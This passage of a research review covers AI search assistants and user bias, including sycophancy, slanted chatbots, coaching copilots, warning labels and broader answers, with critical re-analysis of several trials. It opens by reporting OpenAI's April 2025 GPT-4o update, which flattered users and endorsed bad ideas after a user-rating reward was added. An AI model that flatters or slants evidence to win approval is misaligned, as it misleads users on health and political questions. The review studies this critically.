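OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 is the best-known case of such training going wrong. On 25 April, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The company later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

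Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The episode shows that users' approval can be misleading, though not how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the company had made several changes at once.

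Developers have since published more detailed rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. It also says the facts in an answer to an objective question should stay the same however the user words the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out sycophancy and flattery. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

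OpenAI's rule about wording is easy to test by asking the same question in two ways, which is roughly what Adas and colleagues did. The triangle answers would fail this test. The rule is harder to apply to "How does traction relieve low back pain?", because an accurate description of the supposed mechanism could technically follow the rule and still leave the patient thinking that traction works. The assistant also needs to tell her whether it works, even though she didn't ask.

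### What a slanted assistant does to its users

For their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots that leaned towards or against each person's existing view. They removed documents supporting the other side, kept the neutral ones, and wrote prompts that slanted the answers. They analysed data from 223 people (the paper's introduction gives 213), who followed the same procedure as in the first experiment.

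| | Assistant agrees with the user | Neutral | Assistant opposes the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of queries supporting the user's view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Shift towards a stronger version of that view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Surplus of essay sentences supporting the view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the supporting article (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
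| Extra trust in the supporting article (five-point scale) | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

People made between three and four queries each. Those with the agreeable assistant made about one and a half more queries for their own side than against it, compared with about half a query more for those with the neutral assistant. The agreeable group's attitudes also hardened slightly, though the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

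The opposing assistant did little to reduce the bias. People asked it almost as many one-sided questions as they asked the neutral one, and their attitudes moved no further towards the other side. Their essays were more balanced, though the difference was only borderline significant and they had fewer supporting documents to draw on. Sharma and colleagues also had to keep the slant fairly mild because, in pilot tests, a strongly biased assistant repeated its opinions instead of answering, and people quickly lost interest.

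The agreeable assistant raised the surplus of one-sided questions by 27 points, while the opposing one lowered it by three. If people were just following up out of habit on whatever they had read, the two effects should have been about the same size. People seem to have taken up agreeable leads and ignored disagreeable ones, which suggests the bias comes partly from a wish to defend their views. Such a wish is most likely on contested political topics.

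This comparison has a weakness because Sharma and colleagues took the neutral group from the first experiment's chatbot users and recruited the other groups separately. It is safer to compare the agreeable and opposing groups with each other. They differed clearly in their queries, essays and agreement with the articles, so the direction of the slant mattered, though its effect relative to a neutral assistant is less certain.

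People also rated the opposing assistant as biased against their view, but didn't rate the agreeable assistant as detectably more biased than the neutral one. A patient whose assistant echoes her views is therefore unlikely to complain, and a developer who relies on complaints will hear mostly about answers that challenge people.

### Flattering tone and slanted content

Flattering a user and slanting the evidence are separate things an assistant can do, and *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment that varied them independently. Participants received search results for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. The accompanying messages were either neutral or highly sycophantic in tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on participants' attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own.

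This suggests that designers should correct slant in the retrieved evidence before they address sycophancy. But the experiment used a little-known topic, ranked-choice voting, and an assistant has little to agree with when the user has no opinion. Sycophancy could matter more when it endorses a belief the person already holds, which this experiment wasn't designed to test. Participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both slant and sycophancy. People who thought of machines as especially objective were more easily swayed by slanted content, whereas those who already trusted AI were less easily swayed.

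A summary can also tilt towards good news when the user has expressed no view. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues found that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases. They also gave 70 people either product reviews or model-written summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

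That gap comes from examples the researchers chose where the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, so it doesn't describe the average summary. Nobody actually bought anything, either. An early version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), counted the changes in both directions for 1,000 Amazon reviews. GPT-3.5 made about 8% of them more positive and about 8% less positive. The most common change in all four models was from positive to neutral, which suggests that models make reviews more neutral more often than they make them more positive.

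Quan and Shen (2026) got a different result in *Soft Deception by Design*, which studied AI summaries of TripAdvisor reviews for 905 hotels. Holtz, discussing their work, describes a "striking" positive bias. Both findings may be right, because TripAdvisor's summaries come from a commercial product, while Alessa and colleagues wrote their own prompts for fairly small models. Whether summaries lean positive probably depends on who designs them and what they hope to sell, so a traction clinic's chatbot would deserve the same suspicion.

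### Could one answer widen what people see?

A written answer also has an advantage over a list of links, because the user can't skip the pages she dislikes. Before their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues raised the possibility that a neutral model combining several articles could show people a wider range of views than they would choose themselves.

In White and Horvitz's balanced experiment, people who believed in a treatment made 70% of their clicks on pages that agreed with them. If such a person opens two pages and chooses each independently, the chance that both agree with her is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. An assistant that wrote from all ten pages would show her both sides every time.

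A user might still read selectively. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, chatbot users spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that didn't. Part of that gap is probably because they had asked for more agreeable answers and so had more of them to read. Even so, they spent some time on the other side, whereas someone who skips a search link doesn't read the page at all.

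Some evidence suggests that people learn from AI answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people gained as much accurate political knowledge from talking to a model as from searching for themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that AI advice reduced polarisation more among people who often used AI outside the experiment. This result would be less likely if regular use mainly taught people to get AI to agree with them, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

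But when the user stops picking the sources, the system picks them. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to 11,000 real queries and found significant biases in which sources AI search systems cite. So even if the user asks a fair question, she may never learn which pages the assistant left out.

A single answer can widen or narrow a patient's view, depending on which part of her search was biased. If she asks a fair question but would have clicked only on pages she liked, the answer should help, because she no longer chooses the pages. If she asks how traction relieves back pain, her question already assumes that it does, and the answer can make things worse unless the assistant also searches for whether traction works.

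## Copilots that coach users to check sources

An assistant's answers can echo the user, so one remedy is a copilot that coaches users to find and check sources instead of answering for them. When the back-pain patient asks whether traction helps, the copilot asks her where she would look and how she would decide whether to trust what she found. Its designers hope she will work out the answer herself and do better on the next question too.

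Elsweiler (2026), in *From Tool to Teacher*, sorts such designs by the teaching theories behind them. Besides boosts, they include scaffolding, which helps a learner with a task slightly too hard for her and withdraws the help as she improves, so the system has to detect her improvement. In a cognitive apprenticeship, an expert thinks aloud, coaches the learner and gradually hands over the work. Elsweiler notes that boosts depend on the user's motivation and prior knowledge.

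### Lateral reading and SIFT

Most of what these copilots teach comes from professional fact-checkers, who practise lateral reading. Suppose the patient finds a page claiming that nine in ten people improve with traction. A fact-checker reading laterally would open a new tab, search for the organisation behind the page, and learn within a minute that it sells traction. Studying the page itself won't help her much, because anyone can make a page look professional.

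SIFT makes this a four-step routine. The patient stops before she believes or shares the claim. She investigates the source and learns that it is a clinic. She finds better coverage, such as the Cochrane review. Then she traces the "nine in ten" to its original context, and might find that the clinic surveyed its own customers and had no comparison group. Some copilots add click restraint, which means scanning the whole list of results before opening any of them.

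McGrew (2023) reviewed attempts to teach lateral reading to people from primary school age to adulthood, and found evidence that this teaching improves how people judge online information. A copilot has to fit the same teaching into the few minutes someone spends looking for an answer about her back.

SIFT doesn't make the patient check every source with equal care. If she is defending a belief, she could investigate Cochrane thoroughly and trust the clinic without checking it. SIFT also suits web pages better than AI overviews, which have no author to look up. To check an overview, she has to open the pages it drew on.

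### The trial

Bink and colleagues tested a coaching copilot on 261 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person got one of the three medical questions at random. According to Cochrane reviews, melatonin helps with jet lag, but traction doesn't help low back pain and antioxidants don't help female subfertility. People searched as they liked, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers paid each person £1 for the task, which they expected to take seven minutes.

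They also randomly assigned each person one of three interfaces. The first was a plain page of ten results. The second added the deliberately wrong AI overview. The third had the same overview plus a chat panel, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was presented as a "Digital Literacy Copilot". Its instructions were to teach lateral reading and SIFT and to leave answering the medical question to the user. It had access only to what people typed into the chat, not to their queries, clicks or results.

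| | Plain results | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Average number of queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened, among those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Pages opened, among everyone (calculated) | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.68 |

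The wrong overview cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of the odds with plain results (odds ratio 0.26, p < 0.001), after adjusting for the question and for how familiar people were with the topic. The results supported none of the researchers' four predictions, which were that the copilot would make people more accurate and more confident, and lead them to open more pages and make more queries.

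Accuracy depended more on the question than on the interface. People were right 89.4% of the time about melatonin, 41.7% about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Melatonin was the only one of the three treatments that works, so this pattern fits the lean towards "yes" that also appeared in people's clicks. However, melatonin may just be the best known of the three.

### Did the copilot cancel out the wrong overview?

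Bink and colleagues write that copilot users matched the plain-results group despite seeing the same wrong overview as the second group, and they suggest that the coaching may have offset the overview's effect. They base the match on the lack of a statistically significant difference between the copilot and plain-results groups. But the copilot group's odds of a correct answer were about half those of the plain-results group (odds ratio 0.49, p = 0.043). This difference wasn't significant because the researchers were testing four predictions and had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125.

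A stricter threshold protects against announcing an effect that isn't there. It doesn't turn a large, uncertain difference into evidence of no difference. The regression gives a coefficient of −0.71 with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is

e^(−0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.35) = 0.25 to 0.98

If 66% of people would answer a question correctly with plain results, this interval is consistent with anywhere from about 33% to 65% answering it correctly with the wrong overview and the copilot. To show that the two groups performed about equally well, the researchers would have had to choose in advance a range of differences small enough to ignore, then show that the whole interval fell within that range.

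Comparing the copilot group with the plain-results group also mixes two changes, since the copilot group had both a wrong overview and a coach. The group with the wrong overview but no coach is the better comparison, but Bink and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between it and the copilot group. The percentages imply that 48 of 92 people answered correctly with the copilot and 35 of 81 without it, a gain of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6 to 24). Adjusting for which question people answered would probably strengthen the result somewhat, since the adjusted odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with the copilot, but the gain could still easily be due to chance.

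The copilot may well have helped. A trial would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 9 points at the usual significance threshold. It should also include a group with the copilot and plain results, which this trial lacked. Without that group, we can't tell whether coaching helps only when there is a wrong answer to resist, or whether it reduces accuracy when there isn't one.

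### Talking instead of looking

Nearly everyone who had the copilot used it (89 of 92 people), and 92% turned to it before they searched. Conversations took up an average of three minutes of a seven-minute task. Kilian (2026), in *Full paper at CHIIR 2026*, a University of Regensburg news item on the trial, reports the researchers' explanation that people might otherwise have spent that time exploring the results.

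Bink and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in the number of pages opened, but that comparison seems to have left out everyone who opened nothing. The published averages match the trial's total of 311 clicks only if they cover just the 166 people who opened at least one page. Counting everyone, people with the copilot, which was built to encourage wider reading, opened 0.68 pages on average, compared with 1.70 for people with plain results. In a separate test, the researchers did find a clear difference in whether people opened any pages.

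People who opened a page were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This is only a correlation. Careful people may both open pages and answer correctly, and the plain-results group, which opened the most pages, also had no wrong overview to mislead it. The share of people who opened a page was 42.8 points lower in the copilot group than in the plain-results group. If opening a page does raise someone's chance of being right by 22 points, this difference would lower the copilot group's accuracy by about 9 points (0.428 × 22), most of the 14-point gap between the two groups.

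The same calculation doesn't explain the comparison with the overview group. Fewer people opened a page with the copilot than with the overview alone, but more were right. Perhaps talking about how to check sources made copilot users distrust the overview, as the researchers hoped. They may also have paid less attention to it because they were busy with the chat.

### What people told the copilot

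The conversations show that some people did reflect. One said the copilot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking", and another said it "made me question myself, which was good". Some described looking up a source separately or comparing several sites. Others changed their search terms after the copilot's advice, such as by adding "UK". The copilot also exposed mistakes that a teacher could correct. One person thought HTTPS meant a site was trustworthy, but HTTPS only encrypts the connection, and a fraudulent site can have it too.

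Many people wanted an answer instead. One asked, "Can you tell me?", which became the paper's title. Another complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The objection is fair, because teaching by questions works best when the learner already knows part of the answer. Someone who has never heard of a systematic review (a study that gathers and weighs all the trials on a question) can't suggest looking for one, however many questions the copilot asks. Some people gave up after one exchange, when the copilot said it would help them find the answer but not provide it.

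Several people asked for a compromise, such as an option to get an answer or a copilot that stays in the background until users call on it. More experienced searchers sometimes found the advice redundant, and one person thought it would suit beginners.

Bink and colleagues overinterpret their results. They take the copilot group's slightly lower confidence as a sign of more accurate self-assessment, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.298). They also write that longer conversations were associated with more correct answers, but that association wasn't significant either (p = 0.105), and they had excluded people who left after one exchange. People who stay for a long lesson probably differ from those who leave, so even a strong association wouldn't show that the lesson worked.

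### Tips without a conversation

The same team then tested tips without a chat. In *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 170 people searched for the answer to one of six medical questions. Some saw plain results, and 74 had a sidebar of short tips. The first tip offered searches for unfamiliar terms. After the first query, a second suggested adding words such as "systematic review", with ready-made queries to click. A third appeared if someone opened nothing for 20 seconds. The last appeared when people returned from the first page they opened. It encouraged them to compare sources and warned them about confirmation bias. The tips were the same for everyone with the same question.

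The tips changed behaviour far more than the chat had. People with the sidebar opened 2.64 results on average, compared with 1.30 for people without it, and made 75% more queries. But 73.0% of people with the sidebar answered correctly, compared with 73.2% of those without it.

This result counts against the idea that the first copilot failed only because people opened too few pages. Here they opened twice as many and were no more accurate. Part of the reason is that everyone with plain results got three of the six questions right, leaving no room for improvement on those. People with the tips did slightly better on the three harder questions and slightly worse on the easy ones, but with about a dozen people per question in the sidebar group, one person's answer moves a question's score by about eight points. The extra pages may also have repeated the same answer. If most of the available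 pages answer "yes", someone who reads three instead of one will often find the same answer in all of them.

In an earlier experiment on controversial topics, published in 2024, Bink and Elsweiler showed people search tips above or beside the results. *Boosting Debated Topics*, a University of Regensburg outline of research on this question, set the goal of getting people to open more results and learn more. According to Elsweiler's later summary, the tips led to more balanced exploration, but the paper on the sidebar lists them among the boosts that failed to increase engagement. Both can be true if people opened the same number of pages but chose a more balanced mix. That change would be more useful for correcting a preference for one side than opening more pages.

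General appeals to open-mindedness seem to do less. *From Potential to Practice* (Rieger, Bredius and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to increase intellectual humility, meaning awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs could be wrong. People read a short account of its benefits, filled in a questionnaire about their own humility, or did both. In a preliminary study of 240 people, these exercises raised self-reported humility about a topic on which participants held a strong view. Reading the account raised it by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But in the main experiment, with 299 people who also held strong views, none of the exercises changed which results people chose or how diligently they searched.

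Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations, which again concern habit and motive. A familiar results page may trigger people's usual routine, or people with strong opinions may be unwilling to act on the humility they report. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. People may also rate themselves as more humble because they have just read that humility is a virtue.

More specific questions, asked at the right moment, look more promising. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025), 40 students spent up to 25 minutes using Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to research how AI affects education. Half received prompts such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" The prompts appeared to come from software, but a researcher watched each student's screen and chose when to send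 them.

Students who received prompts covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for students who didn't (p = 0.006). They also clicked on more sources, 3.75 against 2.75, but that difference could be due to chance. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 with prompts. The most popular prompt was the question about missing perspectives. One student said it made them realise they had collected only positive points because those were what Perplexity had given them.

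Some students ignored the prompts because they arrived in the middle of a thought. One student, when asked to summarise what they had learned, had Perplexity write a summary first. Singh and colleagues found that students searched more broadly, but the essay topic had no single right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the students ended up with more accurate beliefs.

### Whether the skill lasts

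Bink and colleagues couldn't test whether people keep checking sources without the copilot, because each person searched only once and had the copilot throughout. One participant promised to use the advice in future, but the researchers didn't follow up. A proper test would bring people back a few weeks later with a new question and no copilot.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both groups got slightly better at telling reliable material from unreliable material, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including the untrained group, and they no longer differed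 detectably.

On average, the lesson in lateral reading lowered people's trust in bad sources, while the lesson in searching for claims raised their trust in good ones. The researchers found no sign that the lessons backfired. This somewhat eases the concern that teaching people to evaluate sources makes them better at dismissing unwelcome evidence. But the trial tested judgements of news outlets and claims, and a patient defending a treatment she has paid for may behave differently.

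Elsweiler's summary of research on search tools reports similarly mixed results. In one study, search tips improved people's knowledge of search features, and the improvement was still there a week later. In another, instructional support changed how people searched but didn't help them learn more about their topic, and live feedback could distract them.

When an assistant supplies the answer, users may not learn to judge for themselves. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real. Talking to an AI system raised their accuracy from about 60% to 90%, but their accuracy fell back to 60% when they judged new items alone.

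The same team followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In each of three sessions, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a persuasive assistant that could search the web, and then judged new items without help. The assistant raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some or all of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people were fresh, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance.

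Rani and colleagues also looked at which conversation styles correlated with better judgement. When the assistant asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better alone afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). A coaching copilot relies on this trade-off between immediate accuracy and later skill.

The correlations only weakly support it, though. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned from one session to the next. But the assistant argued with people who had answered wrongly and encouraged those who had answered correctly, so better judges may simply have had a different kind of conversation. The researchers also tested many styles, and with that many comparisons, a result with p = 0.047 could easily occur by chance.

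People's reports that they learned aren't enough to show that they did. Over the month, 27% of the participants went from doubting the assistant to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to spot false information. But the group as a whole showed no improvement in accuracy when working without the assistant.

### The steps that coaching reaches

Coaching mainly addresses the last two steps of an AI-assisted search, choosing what to open and judging it. It can also improve the wording of a query, as the sidebar did by suggesting "systematic review", but it doesn't change what the software retrieves or writes. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, the incorrect overview stayed on the page however good the conversation was.

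Their copilot also couldn't detect a narrow query, such as "benefits of traction for back pain", unless the patient mentioned it. That is a serious gap because lateral reading requires people to search again, and some people become more likely to believe a false story after searching to check it. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), a reanalysis of data from an earlier experiment by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, found that how people searched mattered more to their trust in a fake article than whether they searched at all. Aslett and colleagues argue that people often copy words from the doubtful article into their query, and those words lead to other low-quality pages that repeat the claim. A patient who checks a clinic's page by searching for the clinic's own name for its treatment could make the same mistake and think she had confirmed the claim independently.

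The researcher who sent the prompts in Singh and colleagues' experiment had an advantage over the copilot, because they could see when a student was following only one viewpoint and ask about the others at that moment. Software that can read the user's queries could try the same. But one student thought the prompt would be more useful if it named the missing perspectives, and that student is probably right if people ask narrow questions without noticing. The copilot would have to search for those perspectives before it could name them, so it might as well show the user what it found.

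## Warnings, labels and broader answers

An assistant that has found the missing perspectives can add them to its answer without the user having to do anything. Its designers could instead ask users to correct the bias themselves, for example by searching again, imagining the opposite search, or thinking twice before opening a page that agrees with them. This leaves users in control, but it has no effect unless they act on the request. Leung and Urminsky, whose earlier experiments showed that people's beliefs shape their search terms, tested both approaches.

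### Searching again, or imagining the opposite search

Leung and Urminsky tested whether people notice that their first results are one-sided and broaden their next query without help. They had 130 people rate their beliefs about caffeine, write a search term and look it up on Google. Half of them then did a second search before giving their final rating.

The correlation between prior and final beliefs was 0.58 among people who searched once and 0.73 among people who searched twice, so the second search didn't weaken it. The increase may be due to chance, since the published p-value of 0.08 is one-sided and the two-sided value is about 0.16. Although the study was small, its results are compatible with only a modest weakening, from 0.58 to roughly 0.50. A person who first searches for "benefits of coffee" probably bases her second query on the same belief.

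Broader results may also have less effect in later searches. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) took 1,321 people through three queries on topics such as zoos and school uniforms. They controlled which results appeared and required people to open at least three for each query. Most of the change in attitudes came with the first query, though some of it was probably the usual drift of strong ratings back towards the average. Still, a designer who wants to broaden a user's view should include the other side in the first answer rather than in a follow-up.

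Imagining another search had a larger effect than making one. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine. Before searching, half considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The rest considered this only after rating their beliefs, so it could not affect the ratings.

Among people who got the question late, those who searched for caffeine's benefits rated it 5.16 on average and those who searched for its risks rated it 3.49, a gap of 1.67 points. Among people who got the question early, the averages were 4.76 and 3.89, a gap of 0.87 points. Based on the test statistics, the gap was about 1.16 standard deviations in the late group and 0.59 in the early group.

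Leung and Urminsky call this limited because a clear gap remained, but removing nearly half of a large bias with one question seems like a good result for so little effort. A better reason for caution is that participants can guess from the question what the researchers suspect, and move their ratings towards the middle without learning anything more about caffeine. These participants also knew that somebody else had chosen their search term. Someone who wrote "caffeine health benefits" herself may not see it as one of two opposite searches, so an assistant would probably have to name the other one.

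The timing fits Tetlock's finding that people use a warning only if they get it before the evidence. However, Leung and Urminsky didn't test asking the question between the search and the rating, so their experiment can't show that asking it late fails.

### Labels and hidden results

A copilot could also intervene when users choose which results to open. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, recruited people with strong views on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms, and showed each person 12 search results, six on each side. For one group, the researchers hid the four results that agreed most strongly with each person's view behind labels that warned of confirmation bias and advised choosing something else. To see a hidden result, people had to click a button stating that they were aware of the risk. A second group saw the same labels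 over four results picked at random, and a third saw an ordinary results page.

On the ordinary page, 58% of people's clicks went to results that agreed with them. Hiding the most agreeable results cut this to 34%, while hiding random ones left it at 54%. People also marked results they would forward to a relative who wanted to form an opinion, and the agreeable share of those fell from 66% to 47%.

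These numbers don't show that anyone thought about the warning. With four agreeable results hidden, only two of the eight visible results agreed with the person. About 10% of clicks went to hidden results. If people had clicked at random on what they could see, the agreeable share would have been

0.10 + 0.90 × 2/8 = 0.325

That is almost exactly the observed 34%. Even if people had kept the mild preference they showed on the ordinary page, the share would have been only about 38%. So most of the effect could come from the effort of clicking a button.

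In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 307 people. They added groups who saw the warning above a visible result, to separate the effect of the warning from that of the effort.

| What people saw | Clicks on agreeable results, 2021 | Clicks on agreeable results, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 58% | 53% |
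| Warning on agreeable results, nothing hidden | not tested | 41% |
| Warning on agreeable results, which were hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warning on random results, which were hidden | 54% | 56% |

The warning alone seems to account for more than half of the drop. Rieger and colleagues report no separate significance test for the fall from 53% to 41%, but based on their standard errors, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error. That would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at the 0.005 they had set because they were testing ten hypotheses.

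They also compared what happened when the labels were on the wrong results. A visible warning on a random result didn't deter people, which suggests that they read the warning, looked at the result and decided the warning didn't apply. When the random result was hidden, people mostly left it alone. This contrast also missed the strict significance threshold (p = 0.02). But 56% of the people with hidden results never revealed any, so they can't have been judging each result individually. Rieger and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid hiding results, because hiding steers people who haven't thought about the warning, and it would work just as well for someone with bad intentions.

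None of the displays made a detectable difference to how far people's attitudes moved, although the hidden results would have looked like a success if judged only by clicks. People who opened no results moved about as far towards the other side as those who opened some (1.01 against 0.84 points on a seven-point scale). Part of that movement is probably the same drift.

The method is also hard to use outside a laboratory. The researchers asked people for their opinions and paid others to classify every result beforehand, whereas a real assistant would have to guess both. If it mistook a worried sceptic of traction for a believer, it could hide the pages she most needed. The method is even harder to apply to an AI overview, which mixes both sides in one paragraph and has no separate items to label.

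Designers can attach a warning to the assistant instead. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning helped protect people who then talked to a language model meant to change their views. Such a warning may help when the slant comes from the assistant. It wouldn't help much with "How does traction relieve low back pain?", where the slant comes from the user's assumption that traction works. A patient who has learned to distrust the assistant might even discount a correct answer that traction doesn't work.

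### Broadening what people see

Leung and Urminsky's other approach changed the search results instead of intervening with the user. They again used a search engine that could secretly swap the search term. 333 people each wrote a term to learn about caffeine and health, then saw ten results for their own term, for caffeine's risks, for its benefits, or for both together.

People who saw results about caffeine's benefits ended up with the most favourable view of it, and people who saw both sides fell in the middle. Those who saw results about the risks and those who saw results for their own search term had the least favourable views. People's own terms probably had this effect because common Google searches about caffeine bring up more negative pages than a two-sided search does. People rated the two-sided results as no less useful or relevant than the results they had asked for.

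Three more experiments compared an ordinary version of a tool with a broader one. Two of them were about how thinking abilities change with age. In the first of these, people read about a debate over whether younger or older people make better leaders. Critics were attacking President Biden over his age at the time, so the researchers left out his name to keep party loyalty from affecting the answers.

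| Topic | What the broader version contained | People | Average belief, ordinary version | Average belief, broader version | Difference (d, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking | A mix of positive and negative search results | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine | Results for the person's own term, alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.30 |
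| Age and thinking | A ChatGPT answer covering several perspectives | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

Higher numbers mean a more positive view. The caffeine result is the weakest of the three (p = 0.036), and Leung and Urminsky no longer count that study as preregistered because a technical fault cut it short.

The ChatGPT experiment most closely resembles using a real assistant. Each participant wrote a query about age and mental abilities, and the software sent it to ChatGPT with one of two hidden instructions.

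| | Narrow chatbot | Broad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What to write | The most relevant and accurate answer to the query | A balanced view of the query, with pros and cons, multiple perspectives and additional details |
| Format | Bullet points | No format mentioned |
| Length | About 250 words | No more than 250 words |

To repeat the comparison, a researcher would randomly choose one of these instructions, put it before the user's unaltered query, show the answer, and then ask the user to state their belief and rate the answer's usefulness and relevance. Leung and Urminsky write that the responses varied only in breadth, but as they describe the instructions, only the narrow one asked for accuracy and for bullet points. A stricter version would isolate the effect of breadth by giving both chatbots the same format and the same request for accuracy, and adding "cover the main perspectives"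 to only one of them.

The length limit was a good choice because without it, the broad answer might have contained more information. With the limit, each sentence about another perspective left less room for the one the user had asked about, but people didn't rate the broad answer as detectably less useful or relevant. With 793 people and p-values above 0.20, any drop in the ratings was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. However, each person saw only one kind of answer, so the ratings don't show which chatbot they would have chosen.

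An assistant can also broaden the question before it searches. In a podcast interview for Chicago Booth Review, *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky said that the effect of slanted wording disappeared on topics where Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing rewrote a slanted query as a balanced one. A short caveat at the end of a ChatGPT answer hadn't been enough to remove the effect, so an answer has to give the other side substantial space.

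A more visible option is to put a menu beside the chat. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching a catalogue of live events. People who could only chat searched an average of 1.10 of its three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for people who used filters and 1.62 for people who used a hybrid of the two. Chat users asked for what they already had in mind, and nothing reminded them of the other categories. This narrowing fits the habit explanation well, because someone choosing a concert isn't defending a belief. A health assistant could show "benefits", "harms" and "alternatives" as headings beside its answer, so that a patient who had asked only about benefits would at least know the other topics existed.

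Users may welcome the choice, since 84% of the 101 people Leung and Urminsky surveyed were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But it takes no effort to express interest in a hypothetical button, and the people who would press a real one may already be inclined to look at both sides. Urminsky argues for the button partly because seeing it would remind everyone that someone decided how broad their results should be.

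### A changed average is not a corrected bias

Leung and Urminsky conclude that broader answers promote "belief updating" and that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user. Their data support the narrower claim that people who read different material reach different conclusions.

The last three experiments compare average ratings across believers and doubters together, so they can't show whether prior beliefs had less influence. Suppose that half of a group believes in traction and rates it 6 out of 7, while the other half doubts it and rates it 2. A perfect two-sided answer might bring the believers down to 5 and the doubters up to 3, which would halve the gap between them but leave the average at 4. An answer that raised every rating by half a point would increase the average but leave believers and doubters as far apart as before.

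Better evidence comes from Leung and Urminsky's earlier study in which a two-sided search term slightly weakened the link between prior and later beliefs. The improvement was real but far smaller than the results in the table might suggest. No experiment compared a broader answer with the question about the opposite search. In one experiment, a gap that the researchers had created by assigning opposite terms shrank by nearly half. In the others, an average moved by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. These are different measures, so the claim that algorithms do better than prompts remains untested.

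The broad chatbot left people more optimistic about ageing minds, but Leung and Urminsky had no correct score to compare the ratings with, so they couldn't tell whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. People gave their ratings straight after reading, so it's also unknown whether the change lasted until the next day.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did measure accuracy. People judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with something at stake for judging well, and the researchers calculated

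false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

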